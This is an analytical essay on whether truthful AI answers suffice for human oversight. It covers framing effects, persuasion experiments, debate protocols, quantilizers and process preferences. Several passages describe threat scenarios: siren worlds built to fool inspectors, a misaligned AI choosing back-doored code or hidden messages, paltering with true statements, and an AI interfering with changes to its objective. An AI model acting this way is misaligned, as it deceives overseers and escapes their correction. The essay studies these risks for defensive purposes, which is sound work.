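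Even asking about every consequence may not be enough. Neth pointed out that an objective can mention every attribute and still be too simple. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up this criticism in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and prove that getting the trade-offs wrong can by itself lead to a very bad result. If no attribute of an outcome could be increased without reducing another, some objective that rewards every attribute will rank that outcome first, however much people dislike it. In their example, a restaurant's AI has an objective that rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

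The size of the error matters. If the town's AI gave the library half its proper weight, it would choose a budget of 4.8, 4.8 and 2.4, and the residents' utility would be 4.01, close to the best possible 4.16. If it gave the library a tenth of its proper weight, the library would get about 0.57 units and utility would be 2.93, lower than under the original budget. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that catastrophic objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

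In the original argument, the overseer weighs the answers herself, so the result about trade-offs applies mainly when a learned model evaluates them in her place. The result about missing attributes applies to her directly, because she can't weigh an attribute she never hears about.

### Futures that look good to inspectors

In the traditional warning, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food did too. He knew that he needed to eat but didn't think of it when he made the wish. A truthful AI would have helped him if he had asked what would happen when he tried to eat.

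A sensible person might still approve such a plan. The flaw looks obvious in an example because the example has to point it out, but people making real decisions don't get that help. They may judge a plan by numbers that are easy to defend in public but that leave out much of what matters in life, or they may have backed the plan early and find reasons to play down its problems. Some researchers therefore worry more about an AI that openly pursues a bad wish people honestly approved than about one that hides a strange goal of its own.

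The *siren world* thought experiment takes this further. In it, an evil superintelligence can act only by designing possible futures and showing them to human inspectors, along with a plan for bringing each one about. It must do this honestly, so it can choose only which futures to show. But the inspectors can examine only a small part of any future, so the AI can design one that does superbly on everything they will look at and contains terrible suffering everywhere else.

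If such futures are possible, an ordinary search could find one by accident, even without the evil AI, just as it could find a plan that a learned judge overrates. The danger grows with the number of plans searched. Suppose one plan in a thousand is good, and one in a billion is terrible but looks better than any good plan. A search through 10,000 plans will find about ten good ones and has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a terrible one. A search through ten billion plans will find about ten terrible ones and choose one of them.

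It should be easier to make people happy than to make them miserable and fake their happiness, which is a reason to expect good futures to win more often. But a future can also win because every detail of it is there to impress the inspectors. Really happy people don't spend all day telling observers how happy they are, yet a future full of people who did might beat a happier one, even if it contained no secret horrors.

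Truthful answers help much more against hidden suffering than against this kind of showmanship. The inspectors can ask whether anybody in the proposed future is suffering badly and reject it if the answer is yes, however well the designer has hidden the victims. They have no such question for a future that is dull, lonely or disappointing in a way they haven't thought of. Some of the most attractive futures might also work by gradually changing what the inspectors value.

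### Things that exist only in people's picture of the world

Even if an overseer thinks of the right question, the AI may have no concept that matches it. The AI researcher John Wentworth called a version of this the *pointers problem*. People care about things in their own model of the world, such as friendship, nature or the character of a neighbourhood. An AI's model might predict every sound and movement in the neighbourhood without containing a single concept for its character.

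Christiano and colleagues list the pointers problem among those most closely related to their own work on getting an AI to report what it knows. They picture the AI's knowledge as a network of linked variables, ranging from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. Humans answer questions by looking at a few variables in their own, different network. To answer honestly, the AI has to translate from its network into the human's. They call finding this translation *ontology identification* and consider it a crucial part of getting an AI to report what it knows.

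A diamond presumably has a good translation, but some things people care about may not. Suppose some residents are choosing between two flood plans and want one that will not disturb the spirits of their ancestors, who are buried by the river. If there are no spirits, the AI can truthfully say that neither plan would disturb them, but that may not help the residents choose. They might then stop caring about the burial ground, or decide that they had wanted all along to show respect for the dead. Either way, they have to work out what they want in a world different from the one they had imagined, and no description of the two plans will do that for them.

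Savage's theory of choice avoids such difficulties by starting with a full list of states and consequences. In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø studied what happens when the list grows. In their theory, a person who discovers a new possibility keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose a resident thinks there is an 80% chance that her street stays dry and a 20% chance that the river floods it. She then learns that the sewers might back up instead, and gives this a 10% chance. The other two probabilities fall to 72% and 18%, which keeps their ratio at four to one.

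The rule doesn't set the new probability at 10% or determine how much she should mind sewage. A truthful AI could tell her about the sewers and give her the probability. But the rule applies only after she learns about the sewers. Until then, she has no reason to ask about them and can't put a value on what they might do to her street.

### Asking what to ask

The residents could let the AI find the missing questions by asking, "Is there anything about plan B that we would regret not asking about?" This could work very well for effects they forgot to ask about. An AI that knows people mind losing their homes would mention the 300 demolitions, and the residents would immediately see why.

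To answer, the AI has to use what it knows about the residents' values to predict how they would react to facts they haven't heard. If it predicts wrongly, it may sincerely answer "no" when the true answer is "yes".

If the residents ask whether any true statement could make them reject plan B, the answer is probably always yes, because somebody could describe almost any plan in a way that puts people off. It would be better to ask for a short list of facts such that, once they knew those, no further fact would change their decision. In the flood example, that list is the five numbers the AI reported at the start, but for a tax reform there may be no such short list.

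If a plan has an effect that people have no concept for, the AI might answer, "Yes, but I can't explain it in terms you would understand." People could turn the plan down based on that answer, but they wouldn't know whether they would have welcomed the effect.

### Rejecting what people can't understand

Questions about how a situation came about, like the ones that separated an ordinary strawberry from one built out of atoms, need a similar answer. An overseer could ask why the people in a predicted video look healthy and let the AI choose between ordinary explanations and a catch-all, "for some reason beyond your understanding". If she rejected any plan that needed the catch-all, she would not have to imagine every possible trick in advance, because the AI would give that answer for any trick too strange to describe.

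This rule would also reject many good things. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. An overseer could apply the rule only to the facts that made her approve the plan, such as the healthy appearance of the people in the video. She could then accept an obscure chemical process in a factory, but somebody would have to decide which facts had led to her approval.

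It also doesn't help with effects that are easy to understand, such as a bulldozer demolishing a house. The residents could trace every step that led to plan B's dry streets, find an ordinary explanation for each, and still never ask who used to live where the new channel runs.

### Changing the questions as effects appear

People don't have to think of every question at the start. Once the library starts closing early, the residents can ask about it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model by letting people replace the AI's objective at regular intervals or switch the AI off.

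The paper measures how much people currently care about each attribute by the utility that one more unit of resources would add. In the town's original budget, this figure is 1/2 for levees, 1/2 for roads and 1/8 for the library, so residents should ask about levees and roads. At 4 units each, all three figures are 1/4. Beyond that point the library has the highest figure, so residents should no longer ask only about levees and roads. The paper proves that each step makes people better off if they always choose the attributes with the highest figures and the AI moves only a short distance before they choose again.

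The short distance is essential. Suppose the town reviews its questions once a month. If the AI moves one unit a month out of the library's budget, the residents can stop it after four months, when they are best off. If it moves 7.8 units in the first month, the library has only 0.2 units left by their first review.

The proof also assumes that the AI doesn't waste resources. An AI that did might destroy the whole library for a tiny improvement in the roads, and people could rule out a loss only by switching it off at once. People must also be able to change the objective, so the method fails if the AI interferes when they try.

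A truthful AI offers a way around the speed limit, because people can review predictions instead of waiting for events. They could look at the winning budget, notice a problem, add a question and run the search again before anybody spends money. This is a big improvement on the model. But when events actually happen, people also run into things they didn't ask about. Anyone who walks past a closed library will notice it, but a forecast about levees and roads won't include the closure unless somebody asks or the AI volunteers it.

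### Staying close to the familiar

People could also limit how much a plan may change. In the simplest version, the AI must leave everything outside its objective exactly as it was. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any improvement in the AI's score is then a real improvement, if the objective correctly values the attributes it includes. They add that it is hard to keep an AI from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

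This protection can also rule out better budgets. If the town's library must keep its 8 units, only 4 remain for levees and roads, and the original budget already divides those in the best way. The rule prevents the residents' utility from falling to 1.94 but also keeps it at 3.47, when 4.16 was possible.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue for limiting the AI's ability instead. They study AIs that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under the conditions of their model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from great competence. A robot with an untrained network would probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot with an equally arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. They prove that the right limit on ability prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

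They also argue that making such an objective safe would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A message of *k* bits can carry at most *k* bits of information about people's preferences, so a thousand yes-or-no verdicts on plans carry at most a thousand bits. This is a serious problem for a model that learns from people's approvals and then runs by itself, but less serious for an overseer who looks at every important plan and can change her mind, because she isn't a fixed objective.

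A *quantilizer*, which Cross and colleagues recommend as a possible alternative to unlimited optimisation, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions instead of taking the single best. Suppose one in a million ordinary flood plans is a hidden disaster, and the AI picks at random from the top 1%. Even if all the disasters score well enough to get into that group, they make up at most

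0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

of it, or one plan in 10,000. A search for the single best plan could pick a disaster every time. One in 10,000 may still be too high if the AI makes thousands of important decisions. The calculation also depends on ordinary plans being mostly safe, and the town might need a plan unlike any that engineers have tried before.

### Choosing at random

Staying close to the familiar still leaves some details open. Many tasks have a huge number of acceptable solutions, and an AI with its own aims could choose among them to suit itself. Suppose a program has 20 details that could each go either of two ways without affecting how well it works, which gives about a million versions that work equally well. If one of them contains a back door for hackers, an AI that controls the details can choose that version every time, while a random choice would pick it about once in a million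 tries.

UK AISI uses the term *unexploitable search* for a method that provides the right kind of randomness. According to its research agenda, a misaligned AI might use its freedom to create openings for future attacks or to leave hidden messages. Randomness in the wrong place doesn't help, because an AI could vary the names in a program endlessly and still leave the same back door in every version.

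The institute's researchers have sketched a game that might produce the right kind. One player proposes a solution and the other checks it. Before seeing the solution, the checker secretly picks a test for something harmful. If the solution passes, the proposer wins. If it fails, the checker wins only if it can produce a similarly good solution that passes. A proposer that favours one kind of solution is easy to beat, so its best strategy is to spread its choices evenly over all the good ones.

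That result assumes that the players have unlimited computing power. The researchers also have to make an assumption about the solutions, such as that every harmful one is a good one with a flaw that could be removed without losing much. Even then, they can conclude only that at least half of the proposer's solutions would be harmless, which is far too few for anything dangerous. The agenda treats unexploitable search as an open problem for theory and experiment.

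Choosing a plan at random would also do little for the river town. It stops an AI from picking out a rare harmful plan, but the plans that demolish homes may not be rare. If 60% of the plans that do well on cost and flood risk demolish homes, then unless somebody asks about homes, a plan chosen at random from them has a 60% chance of demolishing some.

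## How wording and order change the choice

Suppose the residents of the river town have asked about everything that matters, including the homes, and the AI has told them all of it. The fourth premise is that their choice then depends on the facts and not on how the AI presents them.

Rational choice, according to Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, requires that a preference between two options not reverse when only their description changes. Psychologists call this *description invariance*. If *d* and *d*′ are accurate and complete descriptions of the same options, and *C*(*d*) is the option a person picks after reading *d*, then

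*C*(*d*) = *C*(*d*′)

In Savage's theory of choice, describing the same acts differently can't change which one a person prefers. The theory defines an act by its consequence in each state of the world, so two descriptions that list the same consequences describe the same act, and nobody can prefer an act to itself. But a different description of the same facts can change what real people choose, which psychologists call a *framing effect*.

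### Six hundred lives

Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths.

| | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody: 28% chose it |
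| Deaths (155 students) | 400 die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: 78% chose it |

The programmes are the same in both rows, but the wording changes whether people count lives saved, starting from everybody dead, or deaths, starting from everybody alive. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by the way people respond to gains and losses. Each extra life saved or lost affects people a little less than the one before. If the response grew with the square root of the number, saving 200 people for certain would be worth √200, or about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 would be worth √600 / 3, or about 8.2, so people would choose the sure programme. But 400 certain deaths would count as −√400, or −20, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths as about −16.3, so they would choose the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman's full theory also adjusts the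 probabilities.

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982, *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*) tested a more realistic choice. They asked 238 patients, 424 doctors and 491 graduate students to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years, while for radiation the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Others read how many had died by each point, which was 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Radiation was chosen by 18% of those who saw the survival figures and 44% of those who saw the deaths, and the wording influenced doctors no less than patients.

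The effect has been replicated, though it is smaller than in the first experiment. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. That is a gap of roughly 29 percentage points between the two wordings, compared with 50 among the students in 1981.

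### One choice at a time

The grouping and order of the facts can matter too. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people a pair of decisions, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% took the sure gain and gambled to avoid the sure loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better at the same odds, but only 3% picked it. When a new group of 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

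Like the residents who allowed 2,000 buildings on the flood plain, an overseer who approves an AI's plans one at a time is in the same position as the first group.

Wording can also make a partial remedy look complete. Tversky and Kahneman report a study of an imaginary vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it more when told that it worked perfectly against one of two equally likely strains than when told that it worked in half of all cases. If half of a town's floods come from the river and half from the sewers, a levee builder could use the same trick by saying that the levee ends all flooding from the river.

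Training in ethics does not seem to protect people from the effects of order. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked people about pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, and about diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. People who considered the push first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. This effect was about as strong in professional philosophers as in everyone else.

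### Choosing and pricing

Even the kind of answer a question asks for can change the preference. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets like these:

- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50

The safer bet returns $3.86 on average and the riskier one $3.85. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. A common explanation is that asking for a price draws attention to the prize money. The pattern persisted with real stakes, and Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

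Somebody with these preferences can lose money to an honest dealer. If he values the riskier bet at $6 and the safer one at $4, the dealer can sell him the riskier bet for $6, let him swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and buy that back for $4. He ends up $2 poorer, though he agreed to every step and the dealer never misled him about either bet.

The town's value for a home, *w*, could have the same problem. Residents might say that sparing one home is worth 0.05, but then choose plan A over plan B when shown both, which makes sense only if *w* is above 0.073. The town would then get plan B if the AI asked for *w* and calculated the better plan, but plan A if it showed residents the plans and let them pick.

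In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded from results like these that people often don't have a ready-made preference to report. They put one together when somebody asks, using whatever the question makes prominent. Some preferences surely exist before anyone asks, such as the preference not to drown. Slovic's conclusion is most plausible for unfamiliar choices and for trade-offs between very different things, such as money and the character of a district. These are the choices for which an overseer would most want a powerful AI's help.

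### Whoever picks the words

If two true descriptions lead to opposite choices, whoever picks the description also picks the outcome. Suppose a change of wording moves 29 voters in every 100, as in the replication. A plan with 60% support under its most flattering description has 31% under the least flattering, so its fate depends on the leaflet. The same is true of any plan whose best wording gets between 50% and 79%. A plan that starts above that range passes either way. (The gap would not really be the same size at every level of support, but it would leave plenty of close votes for the wording to decide.)

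An AI's wording can sway the choice even if the AI isn't scheming. To describe a flood risk, it has to mention either the chance that the streets flood or the chance that they stay dry. If its training rewarded it for getting plans approved, it could learn which true descriptions get people to say yes, just as an advertiser does.

Wording also creates a problem for the strong claim, whatever anyone's motives are. If the residents want plan A under one description and plan B under another, and have no view about which description is right, then neither plan is simply "what they want", and even a perfectly helpful AI would not know which to aim for.

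Wording is less of a threat to the modest claim, because it affects choices most when the options are close. The town is unlikely to want plan C, however it is described, once people know that it makes a flood certain. Small chances of disaster are more worrying, since "99.9% safe" sounds better than "one catastrophe in every thousand uses". A guardrail helps here because the software compares a number with a threshold, so the phrasing doesn't affect the result, although reassuring phrasing may have influenced the people who set the threshold.

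### Descriptions that say more than they seem to

Some psychologists doubt that these experiments show people breaking the rule at all, because the two descriptions may not carry the same information.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a speaker's choice of words gives the listener information. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it was full before. Similarly, a doctor who describes an operation by its survival rate may be recommending it, and a patient who responds to that wording is using evidence about what the doctor thinks.

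This is a good defence of patients, but it is less reassuring about AIs, because a hint about what the speaker recommends is useful only if the speaker's recommendations are useful. An AI that wants plan B approved will talk about dry streets, and the residents will take that as a sign that plan B is good. The AI's words are accurate, but reading advice into them, which works well with an honest doctor, now works against the residents. They could ask the AI directly whether it recommends the plan and why, and it would at least have to answer truthfully.

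Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, makes a different objection. The first version of the disease problem states that the sure programme will save 200 people, but not what will happen to the other 400. Many readers take "200" to mean "at least 200", and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the sure programme is better in the first version than in the second, so it makes sense to choose it only in the first. Mandel found that the effect disappeared when the text said "exactly 200". But Simmons and Nelson (2013) reported on their blog, Data Colada, that the effect survived when they tried the same change in larger samples.

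A fuller explanation may reduce the framing effect more than one extra word does. Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996) found that the effect disappeared when the disease problem included a reason why saving some people meant losing others. Readers who understand that a limited supply of medicine will save 200 people can work out what happens to the rest.

An AI that gives fuller answers should produce smaller framing effects. It can say that 200 people will live and 400 will die, and explain why. It could also add up the outcomes of plans that belong together, since everybody recognised the better pair of bets once they saw the totals. But even a fuller answer has to put something first, and one that opens with the homes may leave a different impression from one that opens with the flood.

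### Whether framing effects are always mistakes

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that it can be rational to value the same thing differently under different descriptions, even when one knows they describe the same thing. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek king whose fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter.

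According to Bermúdez, each description brings out reasons that bear on the choice, and a person who insisted on a single neutral description might overlook some of them. The residents might see plan B both as protecting the town and as evicting 300 families, and both descriptions are true. Someone who could think of the plan in only one of these ways would understand it less well.

This seems right about hard dilemmas but much less plausible about the disease problem, where "200 saved" and "400 die" don't offer different kinds of reasons. It also doesn't help the original argument, because if Agamemnon is rational, a rational person can have full and truthful information about the consequences and hold two opposite preferences. He still has to decide, and he can't learn from the AI's answers which description to use.

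### Showing both sides

The obvious remedy is to show people both descriptions, which protects them from a speaker who would have shown only one and lets them notice that their preference changes with the wording. Tversky and Kahneman say that people would like their preferences not to depend on the frame, but are often unsure how to resolve the inconsistency when they discover it. Seeing the combined version of the two bets settles which choice is better, but in the problem about 600 lives, it isn't obvious which preference to give up.

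A rival could also supply the description an AI leaves out, as in a debate between two AIs. *Political Preference Formation* (Druckman, 2004) found that framing effects shrank and often disappeared when people heard competing frames or talked with others who had read a different version.

Whether this works depends on the person judging. Irving and Askell conjecture in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a judge who has a bias but will correct it when somebody points it out can do better with debaters than alone. If the judge instead enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, debaters would be rewarded for confirming it and would learn to do so more skilfully. There may therefore be a threshold of ability above which debate improves judgments and below which it makes them worse. They call this "only intuition", and say that the threshold might vary a lot from question to question, or that the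 region between success and failure might be very wide.

Majority voting behaves in a similar way, and its mathematics is known. If 101 judges each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each judge's chance falls to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. These figures assume that the judges are independent, and people who have all read the same leaflet are not. If the leaflet's wording pushes most of them towards the wrong answer, adding more judges makes a wrong verdict more likely.

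Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find or train unusually good judges, as others have done with forecasters. In their informal trials, they saw that even a small misunderstanding can decide the result. When experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge picked the liar after misunderstanding the question, which the honest expert never realised. In the next debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout.

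### How persuasive AIs already are

The same paper proposed using people as debaters because AIs in 2019 couldn't argue well enough, but they can now. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared their change in agreement with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

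| Persuader | Extra agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| AI | About 13 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |

The debaters had picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could give away some of a £1 bonus. An AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

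The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The effects mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. That is reassuring about elections a year away, but it doesn't help an overseer who approves a plan at the end of the conversation, before the effect has faded.

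The argument assumes an AI limited to true statements. The researchers told the AIs to persuade by providing information, but did not impose that limit. Accuracy varied widely between models, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. These results show how weak human judges can be, but not how far an AI could move people with the truth alone.

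The most direct evidence for this comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. When the AI was free to lie, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 11.9 points out of 100. In a separate experiment with 818 people, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by only 4.6 points. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points.

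The truth rule therefore helped a great deal, partly because the AI sometimes gave up and argued against the theory instead. But belief still rose by 4.6 points. The rule was only an instruction, and 5.9% of the AI's checked claims in favour of the theories were false. These false claims don't seem to explain the whole effect, since belief rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The AI was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Strictly, this is a failure of the first premise, because people came away with a false picture of the facts. The disease problem is a cleaner test of the fourth premise, since both groups saw the same figures.

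*The As-If Machine* (2026) is closer to a test of presentation. For some people, an AI turned a distant policy risk into a personal what-if story, while others read an ordinary vignette. In a study about satellites, the personal version moved attitudes 0.54 standard deviations further than the vignette. In one about science funding, the difference was 0.16, and the personal version did not clearly move attitudes more than a placebo. A personal story also contains details that a vignette doesn't, so framing may not explain all of the difference.

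Persuasion by a chatbot is much weaker when it is covert than when it is open. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that is 1 percentage point compared with 21. The experiment didn't compare true arguments with false ones, so it is only indirect evidence about whether truthful answers are enough.

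The paper concludes that surveys overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence outside experiments of the effects that the experiments would predict. But an overseer, unlike a voter, starts the conversation herself, asks about the plan and reads the answer carefully, which is much more like the open conversation. In a debate, she asks both sides to persuade her.

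Hearing both sides should help. Costello and colleagues had a second AI conversation correct the false claims made for each conspiracy theory, and people then believed the theory less than they had at the start. Warnings also seem to help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning before the conversation, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people changed their views less when the researchers told them the chatbot was trying to persuade them. One version of this notice showed the chatbot's instructions word for word. An overseer could ask for the same disclosure, but only if the AI's aims were written down.

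### Allowing for predictable errors

Researchers could also design the debate so that it doesn't rely on a judge always being right. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), UK AISI sketches a way to do this when people are wrong about a small fraction of questions and nobody knows which ones.

As in other debates, Alice argues for a claim, Bob argues against it, and a person settles the small questions at the end. Here, Bob may also mark up to a fraction ε of all questions as ones the person could get wrong. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions. An argument that relied on people finding "98% dry" more attractive than "2% flooded" would fail if Bob could mark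 the questions where the wording mattered.

The difficulty is deciding which questions ε is a fraction of. People might be wrong about only one in a hundred of the questions they ordinarily meet, but skilled debaters could steer every debate towards those. Developers could instead count the questions that debates reach. They can observe these questions, but the questions may be strange, which makes it harder to justify assuming that people get 99% of them right.

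A reader of the post pointed out that questions about any particular subject are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob might be able to mark every question that bears on it. The questions relevant to the river town's flood plans would fit easily within 1% of all possible questions. Alice could then be right about plan B and still have no way to win, and the town would lose a plan it wanted.

Protocols of this kind also require that the question have a right answer. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists many possible remedies for bad human judgments, including giving judges more time, letting them discuss a question and giving more weight to confident judges. It assumes that each output has a true quality that somebody could in principle know. That assumption is reasonable for computer code, which either works or doesn't, but doubtful for the choice about the 600 lives. Somebody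 who picks the sure programme under one description and the gamble under the other has made at most one mistake, and no fact about the disease determines which choice was the mistake.

A protocol could detect the problem. In a discussion of the research agenda, a member of UK AISI's team suggested that a debate might check whether errors on a small fraction of questions could flip the result, and report uncertainty if so. A truthful AI could do something similar for wording. The residents could ask it whether another accurate description of the plans would lead them to choose differently, and ask to see it. If the AI says that most of them would pick plan B after reading about dry streets and plan A after reading about evicted families, they learn that their choice depends on the description, which they would not have learned from either leaflet, but they still have to choose a plan.

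## Preferences about how an outcome comes about

The fifth premise is that if the residents of the river town agree on the facts and wording of a description of the two flood plans, the description includes everything they care about. But a resident might also care how the homes were demolished and who ordered it.

Suppose the residents count each lost home as 0.05 if the town voted for the demolitions, and as 0.1 if an engineer ordered them. The totals are then:

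| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| The town votes | 40 | 33 |
| An engineer decides | 40 | 48 |

Plan B is better only if the town votes for it, but a report on the river and the houses would be the same in both rows.

A *process preference* is a preference about how an outcome comes about or who decides it, not just about the end state. A resident might object to bailiffs evicting families but not to families selling their homes, even if the result is the same. Another might care who decides and insist on a vote. Others care about their own part in it, and might accept the demolitions but refuse to sign the order, or want to help build the levee themselves.

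### The comfortable chair

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen describes a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host told her to sit in it, but if she has to choose for herself, she takes a worse one because she doesn't want to be the person who rushed to the best seat.

Sen called the final arrangement of guests and chairs the *culmination outcome*. The *comprehensive outcome* also includes how the arrangement came about, especially who chose it. If the guest is choosing between culmination outcomes, she seems confused, since she picks a chair she likes less. If she is choosing between comprehensive outcomes, she is getting what she wants, because taking the comfortable chair herself is worse for her than being given it.

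A person's preference can also depend on what other options are available. A polite guest may take an apple from a bowl that holds two but leave the last apple in a bowl that holds one. If we describe her options only as "apple" and "no apple", she has reversed her preference for no reason, but describing one of them as "the last apple" removes the inconsistency.

An AI that watched the guest at parties would learn that she avoids comfortable chairs, while one that asked her which chair was nicest would learn that she prefers them. Neither could serve her well without knowing that she cares who chooses. Process preferences don't always favour human control. The guest is better off when somebody else decides, and a resident who hates voting against her neighbours might be relieved to have the engineer settle the matter.

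### Machines that supply experiences and results

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether people would plug into a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. They would think they were writing a great poem or loving somebody while they were connected to the machine. In his 1989 version, they plug in for life and forget doing so. He argued that people who refuse must care about something besides how their lives feel.

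Most people say they would refuse to plug into the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in Weijers's study turned down the 1974 version, and 71% in Hindriks and Douven's study turned down a shorter version.

Their reasons are less clear. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others may have wanted to keep the life they had. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) describes a test that reverses the story, in which people are told that their present life is the simulation and are offered the chance to unplug. If contact with reality were all that mattered, nearly everybody should accept, but in De Brigard's original experiments about half of the people who heard nothing bad about their real life chose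 to stay.

The machine itself also puts people off. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared it with a pill that gives the same pleasant experiences and a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. People were more willing to take the first pill than to enter the machine, and most would take the second. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the influence of familiarity by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, and the answers split almost evenly.

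So reality seems to matter to many people, but less than the first surveys suggest. This preference isn't much of a problem for the argument about AI, because whether a friend is real is a fact that an overseer can ask about.

Nozick's less famous *result machine* is harder to accommodate. It would produce any result in the real world that its user would have produced. A poem made this way would exist and have readers, but the user would not have written it. Nozick thought that people want to do things as well as have them done. A truthful AI that can carry out whatever its overseer picks is close to a result machine, and every consequence it described could be real and welcome.

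### What people pay to keep a decision

People often want to make a decision because they expect to make it better than anyone else would. To test whether they also value deciding for its own sake, *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) had to separate the two motives.

In the experiment, one player, the principal, could keep a decision or hand it to another player, the agent. Whoever held the decision picked a project and paid for effort, and more effort made the project more likely to succeed. The principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand over the decision. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and handing it over should have been equally attractive to her.

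Each option also amounted to a lottery with known prizes and chances. In the second part of the experiment, the researchers showed the same people these lotteries without any agent or decision to hand over, and asked what guaranteed sum of money each was worth to them. If people cared only about the money, they would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the lottery from giving the decision away about 17% more. People had therefore kept the decision until giving it away was clearly better, and most participants showed this pattern.

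If that figure carried over to AI, somebody whose own plan was worth 100 would turn down an AI's plan worth 110, and she would not be making a mistake. But the participants were playing for modest sums against a stranger with different interests. A person deciding about her own home or child might value making the decision herself much more, or less if she were tired of making it.

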